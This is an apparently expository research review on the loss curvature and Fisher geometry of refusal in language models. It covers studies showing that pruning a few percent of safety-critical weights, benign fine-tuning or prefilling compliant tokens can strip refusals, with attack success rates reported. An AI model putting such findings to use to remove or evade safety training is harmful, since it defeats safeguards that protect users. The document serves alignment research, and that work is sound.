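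For refusal, the evidence is indirect. The same pattern appeared in two versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that researchers had trained further on human preferences, mainly to improve how it follows instructions. The original model had already learned to refuse before this training, so the comparison doesn't show which directions changed when it learned to do so. Developers may also teach refusal through supervised examples, and Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for supervised fine-tuning.

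Even if refusal did depend on small changes to small weights, rounding wouldn't simply erase it. Suppose post-training raises each of a million weights by 0.0003, and a quantizer then rounds them to multiples of 0.01. Most of the weights round to the same value they would have without the change, but about 3% round to the next multiple, 0.01 higher, so the average increase is still 0.0003. The update has a length of 0.3, and the typical rounding error along its direction is only about 0.003.

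That reassurance assumes that the weights lie evenly between the multiples and that their rounding errors are independent. Calibrated quantizers violate the second assumption because they adjust some weights to compensate for the errors in others. The compensation works on inputs like those in the calibration set, but it may leave the errors uncorrected on harmful requests that activate different features, unless the calibration set includes such requests.

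## What changes when curvature is measured on harmful requests

Researchers can keep ordinary text from diluting the curvature of refusal by computing the loss only on safety data, such as harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the two-parameter example showed, this can reverse the stiff and sloppy labels without changing the model.

An early study of this kind used importance scores instead of curvature. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models, once on harmful requests with refusals and once on ordinary instructions. One of the scores, SNIP, multiplies a weight by its loss gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of how much deleting the weight would change the loss. Many weights scored high on both datasets, but about 3% scored high only on the safety data.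 Deleting weights chosen this way raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90% and left general performance mostly intact.

### A safety Fisher from 100 answers

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* replaces such scores with a safety Fisher. The researchers took 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels, and computed the gradient of each answer's log-probability. The Fisher matrix for even one weight matrix would be too large to store, so they multiplied each gradient by a random matrix to compress it to 4,096 numbers, then averaged the outer products of the compressed gradients. The result is an empirical Fisher because the answers come from a dataset.

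In every type of weight matrix, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because an average of 100 outer products has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, even in 4,096 dimensions, so only the decay among those 100 is evidence about the model.

The researchers then tested whether the matrix could show which fine-tuning runs damage safety. They compressed the weight change $\Delta W$ with the same random matrix $R$ and computed an overlap score,

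$$s=(R\,\mathrm{vec}\,\Delta W)^\top F\,(R\,\mathrm{vec}\,\Delta W),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector. Half of $s$ is the quadratic estimate of the rise in the safety loss, apart from errors due to the compression.

Two small models were fine-tuned on seven datasets. Each run either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a trainable product of two small matrices to each weight matrix. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' responses to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

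| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
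| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad (harmful requests, answered) | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all the weights were trainable, the two advice datasets had overlap scores similar to Pure Bad's, while SamSum and the two random samples scored substantially lower. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected by matching gradients on a Llama 2 chat model. Training on it made the Llama model about as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, but its overlap score didn't clearly stand out from the benign ones. A warning would be most useful for this kind of dataset, because nothing in the text would alert a developer. For Qwen, GSM8K was among the low-overlap datasets, yet training on it raised harmfulness to 3.42.

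The researchers suggest that noise from the random compression may have hidden the overlap for Alpaca Top 100, or that its examples are too diverse. The noise could well be large enough to hide a small but real overlap. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers preserves their dot product only to within about 1/64 of the product of their lengths, while two unrelated directions in a matrix with 25 million entries typically have a dot product of about 1/5,000 of the product of their lengths.

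The same noise adds a term to $s$ that grows with the squared length of the weight change $\Delta W$, even if $\Delta W$ is orthogonal to every safety gradient. Some of the differences in overlap may therefore reflect how far training moved the weights. Dividing $s$ by the squared length of $\Delta W$ would help to separate this effect from overlap.

The score also can only be computed from the finished weight change, so a developer has to fine-tune the model first. It could still replace some of the later testing on harmful prompts. Under LoRA, however, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness, even though harmfulness in the Llama model ranged from 1.10 to 4.89. The researchers suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher doesn't cover. The choice of coordinates may also matter.

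### How a fine-tuning path could bend

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that benign fine-tuning can damage refusal even if its gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to the directions refusal depends on, because the gradient changes as the weights move and doesn't stay orthogonal. The gradient of an unrelated task should start out nearly orthogonal to those directions if there are only a few of them among billions.

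Suppose a customer fine-tunes the two-parameter model on the loss $M=-a-ab$. At $a=b=0$, the slope is $-1$ along $a$ and zero along $b$, so training starts by changing only $a$, and someone who checked only this first gradient would see no threat to refusal. But the slope along $b$ is $-a$, so $b$ begins to move as $a$ grows. For very small gradient steps, with $t$ as the step size times the number of steps, $a\approx t$ and $b\approx t^2/2$. The loss on harmful requests is $50b^2$, so it grows approximately as $12.5\,t^4$. It is about 0.02 nats at $t=0.2$ and 0.33 nats at $t=0.4$, and reaches 2 nats at about $t=0.62$.

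In general, let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H_{\text{ft}}$ its Hessian. The path is then

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}H_{\text{ft}}\,g .$$

The argument has three conditions. The safety Fisher $F$ must have nearly all its curvature in a few sensitive directions, $g$ must be almost orthogonal to them, and the second term of the path must point partly into them. With $P$ as the projection onto the sensitive directions, the third condition is

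$$\lVert F^{1/2}P\,H_{\text{ft}}\,g\rVert\ge\gamma .$$

The weighted distance moved in the sensitive directions is then at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. The safety loss rises by half the square of this distance, which is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$. In the example, $F$ is 100 along $b$, so $\gamma=10$ and the formula gives the expected $12.5\,t^4$.

The paper's main result is a rise proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest curvature among the sensitive directions. The extra $\lambda$ appears to count the curvature twice, since $\gamma$ already includes it through $F^{1/2}$. In the example, it would multiply the predicted rise by 100. The factor would be correct if $\gamma$ measured ordinary distance, as in the paper's informal summary, but the proof in the appendix uses the weighted distance and gives $\gamma^2t^4$.

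That proof has a more serious gap, because its lower bound subtracts an error term of order $t^3$. When $t is small enough, this term is larger than any multiple of $t^4$, so the bound can be negative and therefore uninformative. Growth of order $t^4$ is still plausible. If the first step leaves the model's outputs on harmful prompts unchanged, the outputs shift only in proportion to $t^2$, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that shift. However, the curvature of the network's outputs also contributes to the shift at order $t^2$, and it can add to the bending or cancel it. The coefficient $\gamma^2/8$ is therefore exact in our example but unproven for a real network.

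The argument also assumes that the aligned model reproduces the ideal distribution of answers exactly, though an appendix relaxes this assumption, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. If the initial slope in the sensitive directions is small but not zero, direct movement dominates at first. With a slope of 0.01 along $b$, for example, the bend contributes more than the slope only after $t=0.02$. Another appendix lets the sensitive directions rotate during training, which subtracts a second term of order $t^2$. The conclusion then holds only if the coupling contributes more than the rotation.

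Most of the conclusion depends on $\gamma$ being clearly above zero. The paper calls the damage inevitable under its conditions but doesn't measure $\gamma$, because that required too much computation. In our example, $b$ would never move without the term $-ab$, and with $+ab$ it would move the other way, which makes refusal more certain in the saturation example. The overlap scores can't settle the matter because they describe where the weights ended up, not how they got there. Tracking movement in the sensitive directions during training would be a better test, because that movement should grow in proportion to $t$ if the gradient points in those directions from the start and to $t^2$ if the path bends toward them.

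### Concentrated and flat

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes alignment as sitting in directions of sharp curvature, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that alignment makes the safety Fisher flatter. The second paper estimates an empirical Fisher for each weight matrix from 100 harmful prompts with refusals, and another from 100 questions and answers in SciQ, a science test. To describe the shape of each spectrum, it computes the share of the largest eigenvalues:

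$$R(k)=\frac{\text{sum of the }k\text{ largest eigenvalues}}{\text{sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues}},$$

adding up the numerator and the denominator over all the weight matrices. In the baseline model, before the extra safety training, $R(1)$ was 0.491 for safety and 0.271 for science. The gap was wider near the output, with 0.718 against 0.223 in the second-to-last layer. It was narrower for the five largest eigenvalues together (0.657 against 0.516), and a standard cutoff counted 8 important directions for safety and 11 for science.

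The safety curvature is more concentrated, but this may be partly because refusals resemble one another more than answers to science questions do, which could make their gradients similar too. If each of 100 gradients is the sum of one shared vector and a private vector of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another, then $R(1)$ is 0.49 when the shared vector has length 0.77, and 0.27 when it has length 0.47. This calculation assumes nothing about how the network implements refusal. Pairing ordinary questions with a single stock answer would show how much concentration comes from uniform answers alone.

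The model then received extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts, with refusals written by GPT-4o. Afterwards, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher was roughly two orders of magnitude lower in most layers.

Low rank and flatness are compatible because low rank depends on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues and flatness on their absolute sizes. For example, alignment might change eigenvalues of 98, 1 and 1 to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The largest still accounts for 98% of the total, but a step of the same size along its eigenvector now raises the quadratic estimate of the loss only a hundredth as much. So the stiffest direction for the safety loss can still have low curvature. The measured shares come from the baseline model, so they don't establish that the aligned model's safety Fisher is equally concentrated.

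### Could confident refusals explain the drop?

The scale may be lower because the model had become confident in its refusals, not because refusal became harder to break. As we saw with saturation, an empirical Fisher shrinks as a model becomes confident in its recorded answers. Here the 100 prompts came from the set the model had trained on for five passes, and the recorded answers were the refusals it had learned to give.

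In a model with a single choice between refusing and complying, raising the probability of refusing from 90% to 99% would divide the empirical Fisher by 100, matching the reported drop, but the true Fisher by only about 9. The margin's sensitivity to the weights would not change. Real refusals are many tokens long, and training on them also makes the model more confident in their wording, which would shrink the gradients further.

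This explanation is an inference that the paper doesn't test, and it doesn't fit all the results. After the safety training, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples led the model to answer many harmful requests. If confidence alone determined the scale, lower confidence should have raised the largest eigenvalues in all the layers. They rose in the last layers but fell even further in the middle layers. This objection isn't conclusive, because the model may still have refused the familiar prompts in the Fisher sample while failing on the benchmark.

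The experiment would be more informative if it included harmful prompts that the model hasn't trained on and measured the loss on the recorded refusals at each stage and the gradient of the margin. If the margin's gradient stayed the same while the Fisher fell a hundredfold, confidence would better explain the drop. If both fell, alignment would have made refusal less sensitive to small weight changes.

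### What 100 benign examples change

*When Safety Routing Breaks* bases its account of how refusal fails mainly on the rise in the last layers. In the final layer's down projection, the matrix that produces the output of the feed-forward block, the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher grew by a factor of 11.2 after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. The equivalent factor for science questions, in a model trained on them, was 1.2. If safety training had lowered the final layer's eigenvalue a hundredfold, as it did in most layers, the value after the rise would still be only about a ninth of the baseline.

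The behavioral damage was severe. The researchers measured attack success on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful instructions, after training on 100 examples from Alpaca.

| Model and safety training | Attack success before | Attack success after | General knowledge before | General knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 extra examples | 0% | 85.7% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 59.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
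| Qwen 2.5 7B, 256 extra examples | 0% | 72.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 67.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

The paper contrasts this collapse with a mild loss of general ability, which is a fair description of Qwen but less so of Llama. Guessing on the four-option knowledge test (MMLU) gives 25%, and the Llama model with 256 extra examples lost about a third of its score above that level. Some of its failure to refuse may be part of more general damage.

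According to the paper, the model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Higher curvature in those layers would make this step fragile. However, the researchers measured the rise in curvature after fine-tuning had already damaged the model's refusals. A model that is less confident in its refusals has larger gradients on them, so the rise could be a result of the failure instead of its cause.

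In an experiment meant to establish the cause, the researchers copied the final layer's activations at the first position of the answer from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the aligned model's margin between refusing and complying. But only a normalization step and one matrix separate those activations from the probabilities of the first token, so copying them is nearly the same as copying the answer. We would therefore expect a result near 100% wherever in the network the damage began.

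Another test is to discourage sharpness during fine-tuning with ASAM, a training method that favors flat regions of the loss. With 256 extra safety examples, ASAM lowered attack success from 72.4% to 18.7% in Qwen but only from 85.7% to 77.6% in Llama. Attack success was lower with LoRA, at 0.1% in Qwen and 24.5% in Llama, but LoRA restricts the size and form of the update as well as any sharpening. With 5,000 benign examples, attack success with LoRA rose to 21.2% in Qwen and 58.8% in Llama.

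The researchers also selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. These still raised attack success to 54.2% in the Llama model with 256 extra examples, compared with 83.0% for a random selection. Choosing examples with dissimilar gradients therefore gives some protection, but far from enough. This result is consistent with fine-tuning paths that bend, but also with selected gradients that weren't orthogonal to the sensitive directions.

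Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after the attack with 100 examples. Starting the response with a refusal phrase, without changing any weights, lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The paper takes this as evidence that the safety representations survive. However, Qi and colleagues got a similar effect from a base model without safety training, so the effect of the phrase is only weak evidence for that conclusion.

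### Is the landscape for harmful content preserved?

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the loss landscape for harmful content. In each of six models, the correlation between the losses on individual HEx-PHI instructions before and after fine-tuning was at least 0.77. On ordinary data, the correlation was at most 0.55 and often near zero.

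They also compared curvature directly. Starting from the weights of a Llama 3 8B model, they moved along two directions built from its gradients and computed the loss on 32 examples at each point of a 20-by-20 grid. At each point they added the curvatures along the two directions, which gives the Laplacian, $\nabla^2L$. Their measure of change is

$$\text{difference}=\left(1-\left|\mathrm{corr}(\nabla^2L_{\text{before}},\nabla^2L_{\text{after}})\right|\right)\times100\% .$$

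It was 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. In a version with LoRA, it was 12.79% and 71.98%.

A correlation does not depend on scale, so the difference would be exactly 0% if fine-tuning multiplied every curvature on the grid by 11 or divided it by 100. Because of the absolute value, it would also be 0% if every curvature changed sign. The result is therefore compatible with the large changes in scale that *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports. It also covers only two of billions of directions, and refusal may not depend on either of them.

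The loss is also a problem, because Bach and colleagues use the ordinary loss for predicting text. On harmful content, it measures how well the model predicts that content, not whether the model refuses. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing without changing which harmful sentences it predicts poorly. The paper's results suggest that this happened. Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.992, but LoRA fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful responses from 0% to 21.4%.

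They use curvature more convincingly to repair the fine-tuned models. They change the weights by

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}},$$

where $H_{\text{retain}}$ is the Hessian of the loss on the data whose performance they want to keep. This has the same form as the earlier solution for changing one output as much as possible within a budget for another loss. It raises the loss on harmful text mainly by moving along directions that are sloppy for the retained data.

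In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair lowered harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0%, compared with 8.1% for the best competing method, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.4% to 76.5%. It was less effective when the attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, with such attacks succeeding 63.0% of the time, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model. The method works only on LoRA weights and approximates the Hessian from about ten pairs of steps and gradient changes, some of them computed on harmful data. Its success shows that changes that do little harm to ordinary performance can restore much of the refusal behavior, which could be true even if the shape of the loss landscape for refusal had changed.

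### Which prompts, which answers and how many

These studies use different safety data, so their results may partly reflect the dataset. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of dataset affects importance scores. They used each of ten datasets of harmful queries to find a set of safety weights in the same model, then divided the number of weights in all ten sets by the number in at least one. A value of 1 would mean that the choice of dataset made no difference.

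| Method | Overlap of the ten sets | Overlap after removing weights that also matter for ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron (scores whole rows or columns) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |

The ranges cover several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For the first two methods, they also cover several cutoffs. A fourth method, which looks for safety weights in LoRA updates, had an overlap of only 0.01 in one Mistral model.

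Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. However, the measure is strict because a weight counts as shared only if it appears in all ten sets. If the sets are equal in size, an overlap of 0.28 could mean that 80% of each set is common to all ten and the remaining 20% appears in no other set, or that as little as 30% is common. Either way, the overlap is far above chance for sets that contain only a few percent of the weights.

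The source of the prompts mattered more than random sampling. Nine of the ten datasets came from one collection and the tenth from another. For SafeNeuron on a Llama 3 model, the overlap fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was the ninth from the main collection, and by 23.7% when it was the one from the other collection. With datasets that each covered a single type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, SNIP and Wanda identified more similar weights when the prompts were more similar, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were at most 0.28.

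These are importance scores, so the numbers don't carry over to Fisher matrices. But the mixture rule also applies within safety data, so the measured curvature inevitably depends somewhat on the prompts. If 1% of the prompts concern cybercrime, a direction needed only for refusing those requests has a hundredth of the curvature it would have on cybercrime prompts alone, and a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them. A larger sample doesn't help with requests that are missing from every dataset.

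The 11.2-fold rise in the final layer is an average over five estimates of the Fisher, with confidence intervals, so it is probably not due to sampling noise. But all five samples came from the same collection, so we can't tell from them whether other kinds of harmful prompt would give the same result.

The curvature also depends on the answers paired with the harmful requests. A safe answer like those in BeaverTails need not be a refusal, while the Fisher in *When Safety Routing Breaks* uses explicit refusals. Wei and colleagues prepared two versions of their safety data, one with full refusals and one with only the opening judgment, such as "I am sorry". The short version leaves out most of the curvature that comes from a refusal's wording.

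One could also measure curvature on a compliant answer, which the model should avoid. The gradient for that answer stays large however confident the refusal becomes, so saturation wouldn't hide the directions that refusal depends on. With a real model, this would work best on the first few tokens of the answer, since later tokens add curvature related to the answer's topic.

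## How changing the parameterization changes the curvature

Changing the prompts or the answers changes the loss whose curvature we measure. But the curvature also depends on the coordinates that describe the weights, so it can change even when the loss and the data stay fixed.

Suppose we describe the same models with new parameters $\eta$, and a function $g$ converts them to the old ones, so $\theta=g(\eta)$. Let $S$ be the matrix of first derivatives of $g$, which gives the step in $\theta$ produced by a small step in $\eta$. Differentiating $L(g(\eta))$ twice gives the rule that appears in the work of Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*:

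$$H_\eta=S^\top H_\theta\,S+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\,\nabla^2g_k .$$

At a minimum every slope $\partial L/\partial\theta_k$ is zero, which leaves $H_\eta=S^\top H_\theta S$. A step $e$ in the new coordinates is the step $Se$ in the old ones, and

$$\tfrac12e^\top H_\eta\,e=\tfrac12(Se)^\top H_\theta\,(Se),$$

so the same change to the model raises the loss by the same amount in both descriptions. The two descriptions disagree about how long the step is. An eigenvalue is a curvature per squared unit of length, so it changes when the unit of length does. Only rotations and reflections of the coordinates keep all lengths, and therefore all eigenvalues, the same in every case.

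### Units and logarithms

Transtrum and colleagues illustrate the rule with a rate constant converted from hertz to kilohertz. The conversion multiplies one row and one column of the Fisher matrix by 1,000. The diagonal entry lies in both, so it grows by a factor of a million, but the model's predictions do not change.

In the two-parameter example, we can write $b=100c$ and use $c$ as the parameter. The curvature of the average loss along $c$ is $100^2\times0.001=10$, while the curvature along $a$ is still about 1, so the direction we called sloppy is now the stiffer of the two. The change that broke refusal, from $b=0$ to $b=0.3$, is now a change from $c=0$ to $c=0.003$. It raises the loss on harmful requests and the average loss by as much as before. Harmful requests are still rare, so they add little to the average loss, and an engineer who watches it is no more likely to notice the change.

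Setting $b=31.6c$ instead makes both curvatures about 1, so neither direction is stiff or sloppy. Transtrum and colleagues note that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any positive definite matrix (one whose eigenvalues are all above zero). This requires the original matrix to be positive definite too. A suitable choice of coordinates can therefore produce any spread of positive eigenvalues.

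Two reasonable parameterizations of the same model can classify a parameter differently. For example, suppose two isotopes have decay rates of 1 and 1,000. If the parameters are the logarithms of the rates, as in the earlier example, each has a curvature of 0.5 and they barely interact, so neither is sloppy. If the parameters are the rates themselves, the curvatures are 0.5 and 0.0000005, so the fast rate is sloppy, because a step of one unit doubles the slow rate but changes the fast one by only 0.1%. An advantage of logarithms is that changing the units only adds a constant to them, which doesn't affect the curvature.

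The eigenvectors can change as well. For isotopes with rates of 1 and 1.1, both rates rose together in the stiff direction, and one rose while the other fell in the sloppy direction. If we express changes in the second rate in percent and leave the first as it is, the new stiff eigenvector raises almost only the first rate. The sloppy one still raises one rate and lowers the other by nearly the same proportion, because few other combinations of changes keep the total signal as close to constant.

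The choice of coordinates still matters in practice. Suppose a computer rounds stored parameters to multiples of 0.01, with errors of up to 0.005. If it stores $b$, rounding adds at most 0.00125 nats to the loss on harmful requests. If it stores $c$, an error of 0.005 changes $b$ by 0.5 and adds 12.5 nats. Gradient descent also depends on the coordinates, since one step with the same step size moves $b$ 10,000 times as far when the parameter is $c$ as when it is $b$. So curvature in the stored coordinates can help predict the effects of rounding or training in those coordinates.

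### Two sets of weights, one function

Reparameterization describes the same model in different coordinates, whereas a rescaling symmetry moves to different weights in the same parameter space without changing the function the model computes.

The smallest example is a network with two weights in a row, which multiplies its input by $u$ and then by $v$. If the correct answer is the input itself, a suitable loss is

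$$L=\tfrac12(uv-1)^2 .$$

Every point with $uv=1$ is a minimum, and all these points compute the same function. At such a point the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}v^2&1\\1&u^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $u^2+v^2$ and 0. The stiff eigenvector is $(v,u)$ and the flat one is $(u,-v)$.

| Weights $(u,v)$ | Eigenvalues | Stiff direction | Loss after raising $u$ by 0.1 | Loss after raising $v$ by 0.1 |
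|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,1)$ | 2 and 0 | both equally | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| $(10,\,0.1)$ | 100.01 and 0 | almost along $v$ | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
| $(0.1,\,10)$ | 100.01 and 0 | almost along $u$ | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

These three networks produce identical outputs, yet $v$ is stiff in one and nearly flat in another. The label describes how much the output changes when $v$ increases by a fixed amount such as 0.1, which doubles a weight of 0.1 but raises a weight of 10 by only 1%. Raising $v$ by 10% instead gives a loss of 0.005 at all three points.

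The flat direction is flat only to second order. A straight step from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,0.9)$ gives $uv=0.99$ and a loss of 0.00005. The loss stays at exactly zero only if the weights follow the curve $uv=1$.

The quadratic estimate of how much deleting a weight increases the loss is the same at all three points. For $u$ at $(10,0.1)$ it is $\tfrac12\times0.01\times100=0.5$, and for $v$ it is $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01=0.5$. Both estimates are exact, since removing either weight makes the output zero. A pruning method that uses this estimate is unaffected by the rescaling, whereas one that uses curvature alone would score $v$ 10,000 times higher than $u$ at $(10,0.1)$.

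### ReLU networks

Dinh and colleagues showed that the same thing happens in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. In a network with one hidden layer, one can therefore multiply all the weights of the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide those of the second by $\alpha$ without changing any output. The Hessian at the new weights is

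$$H(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)=D\,H(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,D,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha=10$, curvatures within the first layer fall by a factor of 100 and those within the second rise by a factor of 100.

Their theorem on the sharpest direction follows quickly. If the Hessian at a minimum isn't zero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry. If that entry is in the first layer, a small enough $\alpha$ makes it arbitrarily large, and if it is in the second, a large enough $\alpha$ does. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it also grows without limit. So does the trace, because no eigenvalue is negative at a minimum.

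A measure that allows a few large eigenvalues has the same problem in deeper networks. If the Hessian has rank $r$ and the smallest layer has $n$ weights, rescaling the layers can push at least $r-n$ eigenvalues above any chosen bound. With a rank of 900 and a smallest layer of 100 weights, that is at least 800 large eigenvalues. Measuring flatness by the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss fails for a different reason: the volume is infinite around every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the region is an infinitely long strip along the curve $uv=1$.

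Sharpness in ordinary coordinates can't by itself determine how well a network generalizes to new data, which matters for the belief that flat minima generalize better. Rescaling changes the sharpness but doesn't change any of the network's predictions. So for any network that generalizes well, there is an equally good one that is sharper than any given network that generalizes badly.

However, the theorems concern which weights exist, and training may never reach the extreme ones. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which flatter minima found by standard training generalized better. Such a correlation could hold among trained networks even though rescaling them could break it.

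*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) shows that training can avoid the extreme copies. It studies networks that multiply an input by several weight matrices in a row, with no activation function, and output a single number. Rescaling can make such a network arbitrarily sharp but not arbitrarily flat. In the example, $u^2+v^2$ can't fall below 2 while $uv=1$. With $L$ weights in a row, the smallest possible value of the largest eigenvalue is $L$. A network of 50 weights that returns its input unchanged is therefore at least 50 times as sharp as a network with one weight that does the same.

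Gradient descent with very small steps ends close to this lower limit if the weights start out small. In the two-weight example, this happens because $u^2-v^2$ stays constant throughout such training. Starting from $(0.1,0.2)$, the weights end near $(0.993,1.008)$, where the largest eigenvalue is 2.0002. For deep linear networks with enough training data, Marion and Chizat bound the final sharpness by four times the minimum if the inputs vary equally in all directions, and by a larger multiple if they don't. All the minima in that setting compute the same function, so the result explains which one training reaches but doesn't connect flatness to generalization.

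### What stays the same

A direction with zero curvature still has zero curvature in any coordinates for which $S$ is invertible. If $H_\theta$ sends the step $Se$ to zero, then $S^\top H_\theta S$ sends $e$ to zero, and the reverse also holds. The numbers of zero and nonzero eigenvalues therefore don't change. Whether a direction is exactly flat depends on the model and the loss, but whether it is sloppy, in the sense of having small but nonzero curvature, also depends on the coordinates.

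The condition on $S$ fails if we write $b=c^3$ in the two-parameter example. $S$ is then zero along $c$ at the minimum, so the curvature along $c$ is zero even though the curvature along $b$ is not. Redundant parameters also add zero eigenvalues. For example, replacing a single weight $w$ with the product $uv$ adds one because many pairs $(u,v)$ give the same product.

A direction can be flat because of a symmetry or because the data don't test it. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes a separate rescaling for each hidden neuron and attributes part of the flatness in ordinary coordinates to the representation rather than the predictor. These rescalings alone give a hidden layer with 10,000 active ReLU neurons at least 10,000 flat directions at a minimum of the loss. Moving along a symmetry can't affect refusal, because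 it doesn't change any output. On common inputs, $b$ is just as flat, but moving it breaks refusal. Counting flat directions on ordinary text would therefore group the two kinds together. Measuring the Fisher matrix on harmful requests as well would separate them, since it is zero along a symmetry for every input.

Away from a minimum, the gradient term in the transformation rule can change even the sign of the curvature. Take the loss $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ at $w=0.25$. Its curvature in $w$ is 1, but in $\log w$ it is

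$$w^2+(w-1)w=0.0625-0.1875=-0.125 .$$

Real networks need not be at a minimum, so even the number of positive eigenvalues of their Hessian can depend on the coordinates.

The Fisher matrix doesn't have this problem. It averages outer products of first derivatives, and each gradient in the new coordinates is $S^\top$ times the old one, so $F_\eta=S^\top F_\theta S$ at every point. The same holds for the empirical Fisher. Changing coordinates therefore never changes the number of zero eigenvalues, but it can change the sizes of the others. In the one-parameter model that refuses with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the Fisher value at $\theta=10$ is about 0.000045. If we use $q$ as the parameter instead, the value is $1/(q(1-q))$, or about 22,000. The same confident refusal looks almost flat in $\theta$ and very stiff in $q$. The weights of real networks act on the logits, so their coordinates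 resemble $\theta$ more than $q$, which is why saturation makes confident behavior look flat.

### Attention and normalization

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have larger symmetries than a ReLU layer. In an attention layer, a matrix $Q$ turns each token's internal state into a query, and a matrix $K$ turns it into a key. The dot product of a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another. For two states $x$ and $y$, it is

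$$(Qx)^\top(Ky)=x^\top Q^\top K\,y .$$

Only the product $Q^\top K$ matters, and it stays the same if we replace $Q$ with $MQ$ and $K$ with $(M^{-1})^\top K$ for any invertible matrix $M$. The value and output matrices, which carry information from one token to another, have a similar symmetry.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, count how many parameters the two symmetries make redundant. For a layer with a single attention head as wide as the model, the four matrices have $4d^2$ entries, and half of them, $2d^2$, are redundant. The share is much smaller in models that split attention into many narrow heads. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096 and heads of size 128, the same count gives at most 1/64. Llama models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, which rules out most choices of $M$, though multiplying all queries by 10 and dividing all keys by 10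 still leaves the layer's output unchanged.

That rescaling divides every curvature within the query matrix by 100 and multiplies every curvature within the key matrix by 100. A claim that refusal is stiffer in the keys than in the queries could therefore depend on how training happened to divide the scale between them. Using the Fisher matrix doesn't remove this dependence, although it does show the symmetry, because it has zero curvature along the rescaling directions, as *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* notes.

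Dinh's transformation doesn't apply directly to every feed-forward layer, because some transformers use smoother activation functions than ReLU. But many current models have gated layers, where each neuron multiplies the output of a gate by a number from an up projection and passes the result to a down projection. Multiplying a neuron's up-projection weights by 10 and dividing its down-projection weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but makes the curvature for its up-projection weights 100 times lower. Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from the gate and up projections, so after this rescaling the same rule could remove different components from a model that behaves identically.

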